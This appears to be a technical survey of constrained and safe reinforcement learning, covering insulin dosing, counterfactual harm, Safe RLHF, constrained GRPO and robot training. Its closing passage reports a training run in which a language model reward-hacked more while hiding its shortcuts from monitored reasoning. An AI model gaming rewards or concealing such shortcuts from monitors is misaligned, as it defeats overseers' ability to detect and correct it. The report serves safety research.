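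Real updates are rarely independent because they often share records. The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues gave the chance of at least one failure over *k* updates as at most 2δ, for any *k*. In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected this to *k*δ and added that nobody had yet shown whether the lower figure, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, holds when updates share records. For 20 updates with δ at 5 per cent, the proven bound is 100 per cent, which gives no guarantee.

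The remedy is to divide one δ among all the updates. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), which concerns automatic changes to an agent's design, describes two ways to do so. If the designer knows the number of updates, K, each can have δ/K, which is 0.25 per cent for 20 updates and a total of 5 per cent. If the number is unknown, update *k* can have 6δ/(π²k²), where π is the mathematical constant and not a policy. With the same total, the first update gets 3.04 per cent, the second 0.76 per cent and the twentieth 0.008 per cent, and the sum never exceeds 5 per cent. The paper's main experiments used neither schedule.

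Stricter tests need more episodes. In the t-test, lowering the significance level from 5 to 0.25 per cent raises *t* from about 1.65 to 2.81, so keeping the same margin takes about three times as many.

The tolerated loss ζ also accumulates. If the company compares each robot with the one before it and allows a loss of 1 each time, 20 updates can reduce the total reward from 80 to 60 even if every test is correct. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by comparing every new policy with the first one. The total loss then never exceeds ζ, but later updates can undo all the earlier gains.

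Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep, in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last and the standard slowly falls. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in programs that make medical predictions. They consider a rule that approves an update if no measure of accuracy falls by more than a set margin and at least one rises. One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detected 87 per cent of blockages and correctly identified 89 per cent of scans without one. With a margin of 2 percentage points, five updates could lower the detection rate to 77 per cent if each slightly improved accuracy on scans without a blockage.

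In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly when the approval rule did not control errors over the whole series of updates. Rules that limited the expected number or share of bad approvals reduced bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes.

With a single total reward, harm can also increase even when ζ is 0 and every test is correct. The company could move from the robot with 140 parcels and 5 injuries to one with 180 parcels and 8 injuries, which raises the total from 90 to 100. Comparing each robot's total with the first robot's would not prevent this, because the total is still rising. The company could prevent it by comparing each robot's injuries separately with the first robot's 2 per month.

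Most earlier guarantees cover fixed records and problems small enough to list in a table. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks and to agents that learn while they operate, which may change their policies thousands of times. It shows that total return, the quantity earlier guarantees also protect, keeps improving if each update stays close enough to the current policy. It also links the guarantee to how well a learned model predicts transitions and rewards. On 57 Atari games, the paper's algorithm matched or beat PPO and other methods.

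### Wrong rewards and direct limits on harm

If the reward leaves out a harm, the constraint does not limit that harm. A company whose reward counts only parcels delivered can be 99 per cent sure that deliveries will not fall and have no idea what will happen to injuries. More records strengthen the promise about deliveries without extending it to anything else. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* notes that its guarantee does not address a misspecified objective.

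Keeping the signals separate protects against badly chosen weights, as the zero-weight rows in the sepsis table show, but not against a missing or misleading signal. A treatment that saved lives but left more patients with permanent kidney damage could pass both tests that Satija and colleagues used.

A designer who can say which states are unsafe can limit harm directly instead of comparing it with the baseline's. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that SPIBB guarantees only an approximate improvement on a baseline it assumes to be safe. So they combine it with a shield calculated from the same records. The designer also has to say which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Like the cautious shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, this one assumes the worst plausible value of each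 transition probability. It also blocks risky actions that the baseline uses, and SPIBB improves the policy with the remaining actions.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four problems, the largest of which was a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states. The shield helped most when records were few. In Pac-Man, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. On a grid of ice with holes, the shielded agent with few records avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

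Their shield does not count the risk the agent has already taken, so the total risk of an episode can exceed the threshold, as in the earlier four-step task.

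## Insulin and HIV treatment, where harm is measured on its own

If a no-worsening constraint covers only total reward, a policy can cause more injuries as long as it delivers enough extra parcels. Satija and colleagues prevented this by testing each signal separately. A separate test for harm still depends on what the designer chooses to measure and on how much harm the baseline already causes. An average can also stay level while some people do much worse.

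### Insulin doses for one simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin makes it fall too low, a condition called hypoglycaemia, which can cause confusion, coma or death. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, used insulin dosing to test a way of limiting one named harm. (Philip Thomas also led the 2015 work on testing policies against old episodes.)

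They call their framework Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that is above zero when a policy is unacceptable. The learning algorithm, *a*, turns data D into a policy *a*(D), and it must satisfy

P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

For insulin, g(π) = H(π) − H(π₀), where H is the expected amount of low blood sugar per day and π₀ is the current policy. In a statement from UMass Amherst, Thomas phrases the instruction as "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia." The user has to recognise a bad day but doesn't need to know which policies cause bad days. The probability is over possible data sets, so with δ = 0.05, at most 5 in 100 may lead the algorithm to a policy with more low blood sugar on average than the current one.

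The policies in the experiment all use one formula:

dose = (blood sugar − target)/CF + (carbohydrate in the meal)/CR

A doctor has to tune CF and CR for each person. Suppose the target is 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), CF is 12 and CR is 10. Someone with a reading of 168 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate injects 5 + 6 = 11 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 12.1 units.

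Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The simulated adult ate three meals a day, of random sizes at random times. Under the doctor's starting policy, each day's settings were a random pair from a range, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. The program could replace this range with any of 27 narrower ones. Its reward penalised every reading away from 108, with low readings penalised twice as heavily as high ones. The separate harm measure counted only the low readings.

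The program reweights the recorded days to estimate how much low blood sugar each candidate would cause, then applies a t-test. It divides δ among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the baseline, so each gets about 0.18 per cent. Among the candidates that pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it again returns "No Solution Found" and the doctor's range stays in use.

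Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials comparing the Seldonian program with a standard one that picked the policy with the highest estimated reward, without any test. When it had little data, the standard program often increased low blood sugar even though its reward penalised it, while the Seldonian program never did. The Seldonian program sometimes found a new policy after a month of data, often did after about 75 days, and always did after five or six months. The standard program also needed roughly 75 days before its failure rate fell below 5 per cent, so the test caused little extra delay.

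As in the 2015 work, the t-test makes the guarantee only approximate. The program also used a second, imperfect model of the patient to reduce the noise in its estimates. Without that model it failed more often, though still in well under 5 per cent of trials. The guarantee doesn't cover the days of data collection. The program can learn only from varied doses, and the doctor's range included settings that caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

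### High blood sugar and other omissions

The new policies increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which damages health over the long term but which the program had not been told to prevent. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, all 32 trials ended with "No Solution Found". They checked the 27 candidates and found that each one either increased high blood sugar or lowered the reward, so returning none of them was correct. From a worse starting range, with CR between 20 and 30, the program reduced both high and low blood sugar.

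The definition of low blood sugar matters too. Doctors usually define hypoglycaemia as blood sugar of 70 mg/dL or below, but the harm measure counted every reading under 108, in proportion to the square of its distance below 108. A minute at 54 counts about 1.8 and a minute at 88 about 0.25, so a policy could remove eight harmless minutes at 88, add a dangerous one at 54, and still pass. This didn't happen in the trials, where time at or below 70 always fell. Thomas and colleagues also tried constraining that time directly, which worked but took more data, probably because most minutes then count as zero.

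Thomas and colleagues repeated the tests on ten simulated adults, with 32 trials for each person and constraint, and the failure rate again stayed well below 5 per cent. Each guarantee applies to one person, which is stronger than a claim about the average patient. But it covers only the harm in the constraint, and they say that their framework does not deal with "undesirable behavior that the user never considered".

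### When the average hides the people who lose

The insulin program can provide a guarantee for one person because it has months of that person's records. A hospital choosing between surgery and medication usually has one policy for many patients, and the average outcome can improve while some patients do worse. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) illustrate this in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time.

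| Policy | Total outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery both times | 18 + 12 = 30 | 1/2 |
| Surgery, then medication | 18 + 11 = 29 | 1/4 |

Surgery harms a patient here if medication would have given them a better outcome at that step. The first policy harms the patient in four of the eight decisions, and the second does so in two. The second round of surgery therefore gains one point in total and leaves two of the four patients worse off. For example, surgery might give the four patients scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1, when medication would have given them 3, 3, 3 and 2. A no-worsening constraint on the average outcome would accept the surgery.

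In general, the harm rate of action *a*, compared with a reference action *a*′, is

HR(x; a, a′) = P( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

where *x* is the patient's recorded condition and Y(*a*) is the outcome the patient would have under action *a*. The rate counts a slight loss the same as a death, so Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which is the average size of the loss.

### Why data cannot settle the harm rate

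No patient receives both treatments at once, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. A randomised trial can compare group averages but cannot show the missing outcome for each patient. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which half the users shown the old version click, as do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to click who otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking. Both explanations fit the results perfectly, and a larger test of the same kind would not separate them.

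Kallus proves that data can fix the fraction harmed only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded traits has the same outcome under one of the treatments. Otherwise the data can only give a range. If the share of good outcomes in a group is m₀ under the old treatment and m₁ under the new one, the fraction harmed lies between

max(0, m₀ − m₁) and min(m₀, 1 − m₁)

In the website example, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, but recorded traits can narrow that range. Suppose half the users are regulars, who click 90 per cent of the time on either version, and half are newcomers, who click 10 per cent of the time. At most 10 per cent of either group can be harmed, so the range for all users shrinks to between 0 and 10 per cent.

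Li and colleagues get a single figure by adding an assumption. They suppose that the two outcomes follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, which describes how strongly patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on the other. The harm rate is then

HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where *r* and *r*′ are the average outcomes of the action and the reference, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. The data supply everything except ρ. If the averages are 6 and 5 and both standard deviations are 1, the answer depends heavily on the assumption:

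| Assumed ρ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 31% |
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0% |

Li and colleagues recommend trying a plausible range of values for ρ instead of relying on one.

### HIV treatment for 8,916 synthetic patients

Li and colleagues then subtract β times the estimated harm rate of the action taken from each recorded outcome, and train an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes. With β = 5, an action with a harm rate of 20 per cent has to improve the outcome by one point to offset its penalty. The designer therefore measures harm separately but still has to choose how much weight to give it relative to the outcome. Li and colleagues note that the result for a given β also solves a problem with a suitable cap on harm. But as the two-state problem showed, a designer who chooses the cap first may find no penalty that gives the same solution.

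They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly measurements over five years. They sorted the drug combinations into four groups and used one of them as the reference for harm. The table gives their estimates with ρ = 0.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Reward only | 6.063 | 0.268 |
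| Harm-aware, β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Harm-aware, β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Harm-aware, β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

The policy that ignored harm had an outcome 81 per cent higher than past treatment and a harm rate 30 per cent lower, even though maximising the average can hurt individuals, as it does in the four-patient example. With β = 5, the penalty cut the harm rate by a further 70 per cent, but it also lowered the outcome by 16 per cent. Across all the values of ρ and β that Li and colleagues tried, the penalty cut harm by between 51 and 76 per cent compared with the reward-only policy.

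There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. Past treatment scored no better than random treatment, which suggests that the synthetic records or the outcome formula leave out much of what guides a doctor's choice. The estimates also reweight each month separately, so they measure a new policy in the conditions that past treatment produced, not in those the new policy would lead to. Finally, the results give the reward-only policy the same harm rate, 0.268, for every ρ, although the formula makes the estimate depend on ρ, so they don't show how uncertain that figure is.

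Li and colleagues also ran two artificial simulations, in which they knew what each action would have done. Their method again had the lowest average harm of the policies they compared. This is better evidence that the penalty works, though the problems were much simpler. Their theorem on harm limits only the difference between the learned policy's harm and that of the best policy under the penalty, so it allows the learned policy to do a lot of harm if that best policy does.

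### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that an agent needs this kind of comparison even when two actions have equally good results. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
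|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

An agent rewarded for survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour the first, because it never kills anyone who would have lived. They define harm as the average of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

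where U(actual) is how well off the person is and U(default) is how well off the same person would have been under a default action, here no treatment. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.1. Subtracting λ times the harm from the reward makes the agent choose treatment 1 for any positive λ.

A designer could get the same choice more simply by giving a lower reward for deaths after treatment 2. But suppose the manufacturers change both drugs, so that treatment 1 now kills the patients it fails to cure and treatment 2 does no harm to those it fails to cure. Suppose also that the cure rates are adjusted to keep survival at 80 per cent for both. Treatment 1 still scores higher under the old reward, although it is now the harmful one, and retraining on new survival data does not help. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any reward based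 only on the situation, the action and the outcome, there is some change in the environment after which a policy that maximises the reward does needless harm. The theorem does not give the probability of such a change.

Penalising risk does not have the same effect as penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each result with what Alice would have had if it had not intervened, and never lowers her expected return.

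Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to clinical trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90 per cent and the drug's average effect by only 2 per cent. However, the model fills in the missing outcome by assuming that a patient's random variation would be the same at every dose, just as Li and colleagues fill it in by assumption with ρ. Even the two imaginary treatments look identical in survival data, and by Kallus's formula each could be harming anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of patients. A doctor could tell them apart only by knowing how the drugs work or why patients died.

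Someone who cares only about how many people live can reject the whole argument, since 20 patients in 100 die under either treatment. Harm aversion can also lead to more deaths. If treatment 1 saved only 78 patients in 100 and still harmed nobody, an agent with λ above 0.2 would choose it over treatment 2, and two more patients in 100 would die. A doctor who sees killing a patient as worse than failing to save one may accept those extra deaths, but choosing λ is then a moral judgement that cannot be derived from data.

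### Compared with what?

Philosophers have long disagreed about defining harm by comparison. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote Ben Bradley, who calls the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced by better-behaved notions. In one of their own examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp, so the refugees are no worse off than they would have been and, by a simple comparison, were not harmed.

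Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one thief robs a man moments before another would have. They count only the direct effect of the first theft, holding fixed the fact that the second thief did not rob him. Without the first theft the man would then have kept his property, so the first thief harmed him. By the same reasoning, the drone harmed the refugees. But Richens and colleagues don't apply this rule when someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They include the torture in that comparison and find no overall harm. The two cases can have the same causal structure, so whoever assesses the harm has to decide which effects count.

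Beckers and colleagues instead define an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held fixed. Richens and colleagues object with the case of a drowning soldier whose officer doesn't try to rescue him. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier, and a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, but under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him, because the test may hold fixed the fact that the second sniper never fired.

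Both definitions need a default, and people with different interests will choose different ones. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies after a hospital's AI system misses a tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the death with what would have followed a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with other results of using the system, which is more accurate overall. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition exposes this disagreement. The designer of a learning agent has to choose the default before training, and that choice can determine which policy counts as safe.

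### When the baseline is harmful

Harm is zero by definition when the agent takes the default action. In the HIV study, a policy that always chose the reference drugs would have a true harm rate of zero, however badly the patients did. If treatment 2 were standard practice and a hospital used it as the default, continuing to give it would harm nobody by this measure, even though of every 100 patients it kills 10 who would have lived untreated.

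Compared with treatment 2, switching to treatment 1 would count as harmful. If a patient's response to one drug is unrelated to the response to the other, 16 per cent of patients would survive treatment 2 but die under treatment 1. Under a strict rule against making any individual worse off, doctors would therefore have to keep using treatment 2, even though the drug itself kills some patients. Richens and colleagues discuss a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2. They choose no treatment as the default because the question is what the drug itself does.

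The insulin guarantee has the same weakness. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that it may only require a new policy to improve on a poor starting one, such as one that causes frequent hypoglycaemia. Suppose a patient has dangerously low blood sugar for 5 per cent of the day, or 72 minutes, under the starting policy. A new policy that also causes 72 minutes satisfies g(π) ≤ 0, because the constraint requires only that harm does not increase, whatever the confidence level.

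An absolute limit avoids this. The Seldonian framework allows such limits, and Thomas and colleagues used one in a separate experiment that predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students. They required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, regardless of how earlier methods performed. With three standard methods, the difference was about 0.27. For insulin, a doctor could demand at most 14 minutes of hypoglycaemia a day, about 1 per cent of the time, as well as no increase over the present level.

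An absolute limit is harder to meet, so the program will return "No Solution Found" more often. When that happens in the insulin experiment, the old policy keeps running, even though it may break the limit. The doctor therefore needs to choose, before the test begins, a fallback treatment known to be safer.

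## Separate safety costs in training language models and robot policies

The harm in a chatbot's answer can't be measured with an instrument, as low blood sugar can, so developers who fine-tune language models train a second model to score harm. They can subtract that score from the reward, or keep it separate and set a limit on it.

### One model for helpfulness and another for harm

The usual training method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, R:

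P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than another answer, about 88 per cent of people should prefer A. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. With a single score, the people who compare answers have to decide whether a detailed reply to a dangerous question is better or worse than a refusal.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers once on each quality. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

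The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings trained a cost model, but rankings alone cannot support a limit. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all the rankings unchanged, so a limit of 0 would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues used the safe and harmful labels to fix the zero point:

P(answer is harmful) = 1/(1 + e^−C)

An answer with a cost C above 0 is more likely harmful than not.

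Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. They considered this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier to set its weight. Because costs can be negative, very safe answers count as credits against harmful ones, as the right-hand state did in the two-state problem. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −1 each and one harmful answer with a cost of +5 have an average cost of −0.4, which meets a limit of 0 despite the harmful answer.

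Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model even for 2023, and ran three rounds of training. From the second round, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. Human reviewers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons, the final model's rating rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answers to the original's about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

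Those figures cover the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so they do not show how much the constraint contributed. A better test compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, using the same kind of reward and cost scores. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the moving multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers. This favours the constraint, although a designer using a fixed penalty would probably search more finely between 0.5 and 5.

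### After Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended this design to models that also take images. It rescales the weights on reward and cost to sum to 1, as Roy and colleagues did, so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates too big. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) went back to a fixed penalty.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with the Seldonian requirement from the insulin study, so the limit must hold with a chosen confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, trades off reward against cost while the model is writing its answer, without changing the trained model.

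The reinforcement learning algorithm has changed too. Dai and colleagues used PPO, which needs an extra network to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. In 2024, Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need that network, for training models on mathematics.

### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and scores each against the rest:

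Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r)/σ_r

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four answers earn 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.5 and σ_r is 0.1, so A is 1 for the first two answers and −1 for the last two.

Training can fail to reduce harm when each answer's cost is compared only with the others in its group. If all the answers to a prompt are equally harmful, subtracting the mean leaves each with a cost score of zero, so the cost term does not push the model towards safer answers. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because the score it multiplies is zero. Groups also often miss rare harms. If 1 answer in 100 is harmful, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no harmful answer.

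### Adding before or after normalising

With a separate cost, the designer can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and normalise the result, or normalise reward and cost first and then combine them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the choice changes what the multiplier does. (Roger Girgis also worked on the video game characters.)

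Write z_r and z_c for the normalised reward and cost, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the group. An answer's reward then differs from the group mean by σ_r·z_r, and its cost by σ_c·z_c. Combining first gives

A = (σ_r·z_r − λσ_c·z_c)/σ_S

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined score. Both terms have the same denominator, so the weight on cost relative to reward is

λσ_c/σ_r

Normalising reward and cost separately before combining them gives A = z_r − λz_c, so the weight of cost relative to reward is λ. Combining them before normalising makes the relative weight λσ_c/σ_r. With σ_r = 0.1, σ_c = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, this is 0.2 × 0.5/0.1 = 1.0, five times λ.

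Four answers with these standard deviations show the effect on training.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score if combined first | Score if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 0.6 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.2 |
| Helpful and harmful | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Unhelpful and harmless | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Unhelpful and harmful | 0.4 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.2 |

Training makes the helpful but harmful answer more likely if the designer normalises first, but neither encourages nor discourages it if the designer combines first. Normalising first is therefore not safer in itself, but it has the advantage that a given change in λ has the same effect on the balance in every group.

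The combined method's denominator also changes with λ. In this group, raising λ from 0.2 to 1 increases the cost's share of the score from 0.71 to 0.98 and cuts the reward's share from 0.71 to 0.20. Girgis and colleagues prove that, under this method, changing one multiplier alters the influence of the reward and every other constraint.

If reward and cost are combined before normalisation, one unit of cost still offsets 0.2 units of reward in every group, as the designer intended. If they are normalised separately, it offsets λσ_r/σ_c units, which is 0.04 here and varies from prompt to prompt. Separate normalisation would therefore change a penalty that a designer had set in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. A constrained method can tolerate this change better, since it adjusts λ until the measured cost meets the limit. Girgis and colleagues accept that their method does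 not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

### Tests of Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues use the name Constrained GRPO for the version that normalises first. They tested both versions on a 10×10 grid with five random seeds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and entering one incurred a cost but did not end the episode. Letting the battery fall below 10 per cent also incurred a cost. Each cost was limited to a rate of 1 per cent.

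When the agent's rewards and costs were combined before normalisation, both cost rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers remained small. With separate normalisation, the cost rates rose towards the 1 per cent limits, training was more stable, and the agent reached the goal more often. The first version stayed well within the limits, but it sacrificed task performance to avoid lava more strictly than the designer required.

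Similarly, in a test with fixed weights, even a lava weight of 0.01 cut lava visits almost to the minimum when the cost was combined with the reward before normalization. The formula suggests why. If all eight attempts in a group reach the goal, their rewards are equal and only their costs differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight λ, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

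The next test used NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, and a 3-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and writes out a planned path. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99 per cent of scenes. The table gives results on real scenes that the model had not trained on. The overall score is zero for any scene with a serious violation, and otherwise depends on progress, comfort and similar measures.

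| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Best fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

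Normalising first gave the best overall score, but PPO-Lagrangian had at-fault collisions in about a third as many scenes (1.4 per cent against 4.3 per cent). It also had the higher overall score on a second set of artificial scenes (0.536 against 0.516). A designer who cares most about collisions would have reason to prefer PPO-Lagrangian, the older method. All the runs with fixed weights scored below the starting model, although Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights.

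In this test, combining first made a constraint too weak. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell close to zero, yet the model kept increasing its progress and never reached the 99 per cent target. The same cancellation may be responsible. When every plan in a group obeys the rules, only the main reward varies, so it has its full effect however small its weight.

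Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics problems. They rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint, so that the models could not sacrifice correctness to shorten their answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Required correct | Correct on test, combined first | Correct on test, normalised first | Correct on test, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
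| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Every model met its requirement on the training problems but missed it on the test problems. The 3-billion-parameter model missed by almost 10 percentage points even with the better method. A limit on harm could fail in the same way if a chatbot's users ask questions that differ from the training prompts.

Girgis and colleagues warn that an impossible limit can stop progress on all the other constraints, so they set lower correctness requirements for the smaller models.

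### Robot practice inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same scheme to robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Collisions can damage a real arm, so the policy trains inside a world model, a program that generates video of what would probably happen next.

For each instruction, the policy proposes 16 movement sequences. One network estimates from the generated frames whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost is the average of the 16 highest probabilities, and its limit is 0.2. The program normalises reward and cost separately before combining them. The networks learned about collisions from 750 simulated crash sequences for each group of four tasks, so no real robot had to crash during training.

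On simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object, SafeDojo completed the task without touching an obstacle in 53.25 per cent of attempts. SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method that trains in an ordinary simulator, did so in 45 per cent. When the obstacles were moved to positions that neither method had trained on, the rates were almost equal, at 49.62 per cent for SafeDojo and 49.50 per cent for SafeVLA. On a real arm, SafeDojo completed 70 per cent of 50 attempts safely, compared with 36 per cent for SafeVLA. Both methods use constraints, so these results are stronger evidence for training in a world model than for using constraints instead of penalties.

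The paper compares its moving multiplier with a fixed penalty on one simulated task. Both runs started with a weight of 0.3 on cost.

| Weight on cost | Completed the task | Completed it without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | 68% | 46% |
| Adjusted, starting at 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| Adjusted, starting at 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| Adjusted, starting at 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| Adjusted, starting at 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

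Adjusting the weight reduced successes that included a collision from 22 to 12 per cent of attempts, but safe successes rose by only 2 percentage points. Such a small gain on a single task is weak evidence for adjusting the weight.

Starting the weight at 0.2 instead of 0.3 raised safe successes by 10 points, far more than adjusting the weight during training did. The weight could hardly move far from a bad starting value because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. With a step size of 0.05 and a cost limit of 0.2, it could fall by at most 0.01 per update. The designer no longer had to choose the final weight but still had to find a good initial one.

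### When the measured cost misses the harm

On the same task, the finished SafeDojo policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit, but it still touched an obstacle in 28 per cent of attempts in the simulator. The paper acknowledges that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not show that the robot meets the original safety constraint in use. The labels also record only whether contact occurred, so a light brush and a hard blow count the same.

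The cost model in Safe RLHF made mistakes too. It correctly classified 95.6 per cent of test answers as safe or harmful in the first round, and about 85 per cent in the next two, after the search for difficult prompts had begun. Reinforcement learning can make such errors more common by favouring harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe. Dai and colleagues limited this danger by collecting new human labels and training a new cost model in every round.

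A language model can also hide evidence of what it is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests but does not work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

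Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

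This was one small run and not part of any model Google released. However, in a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them.

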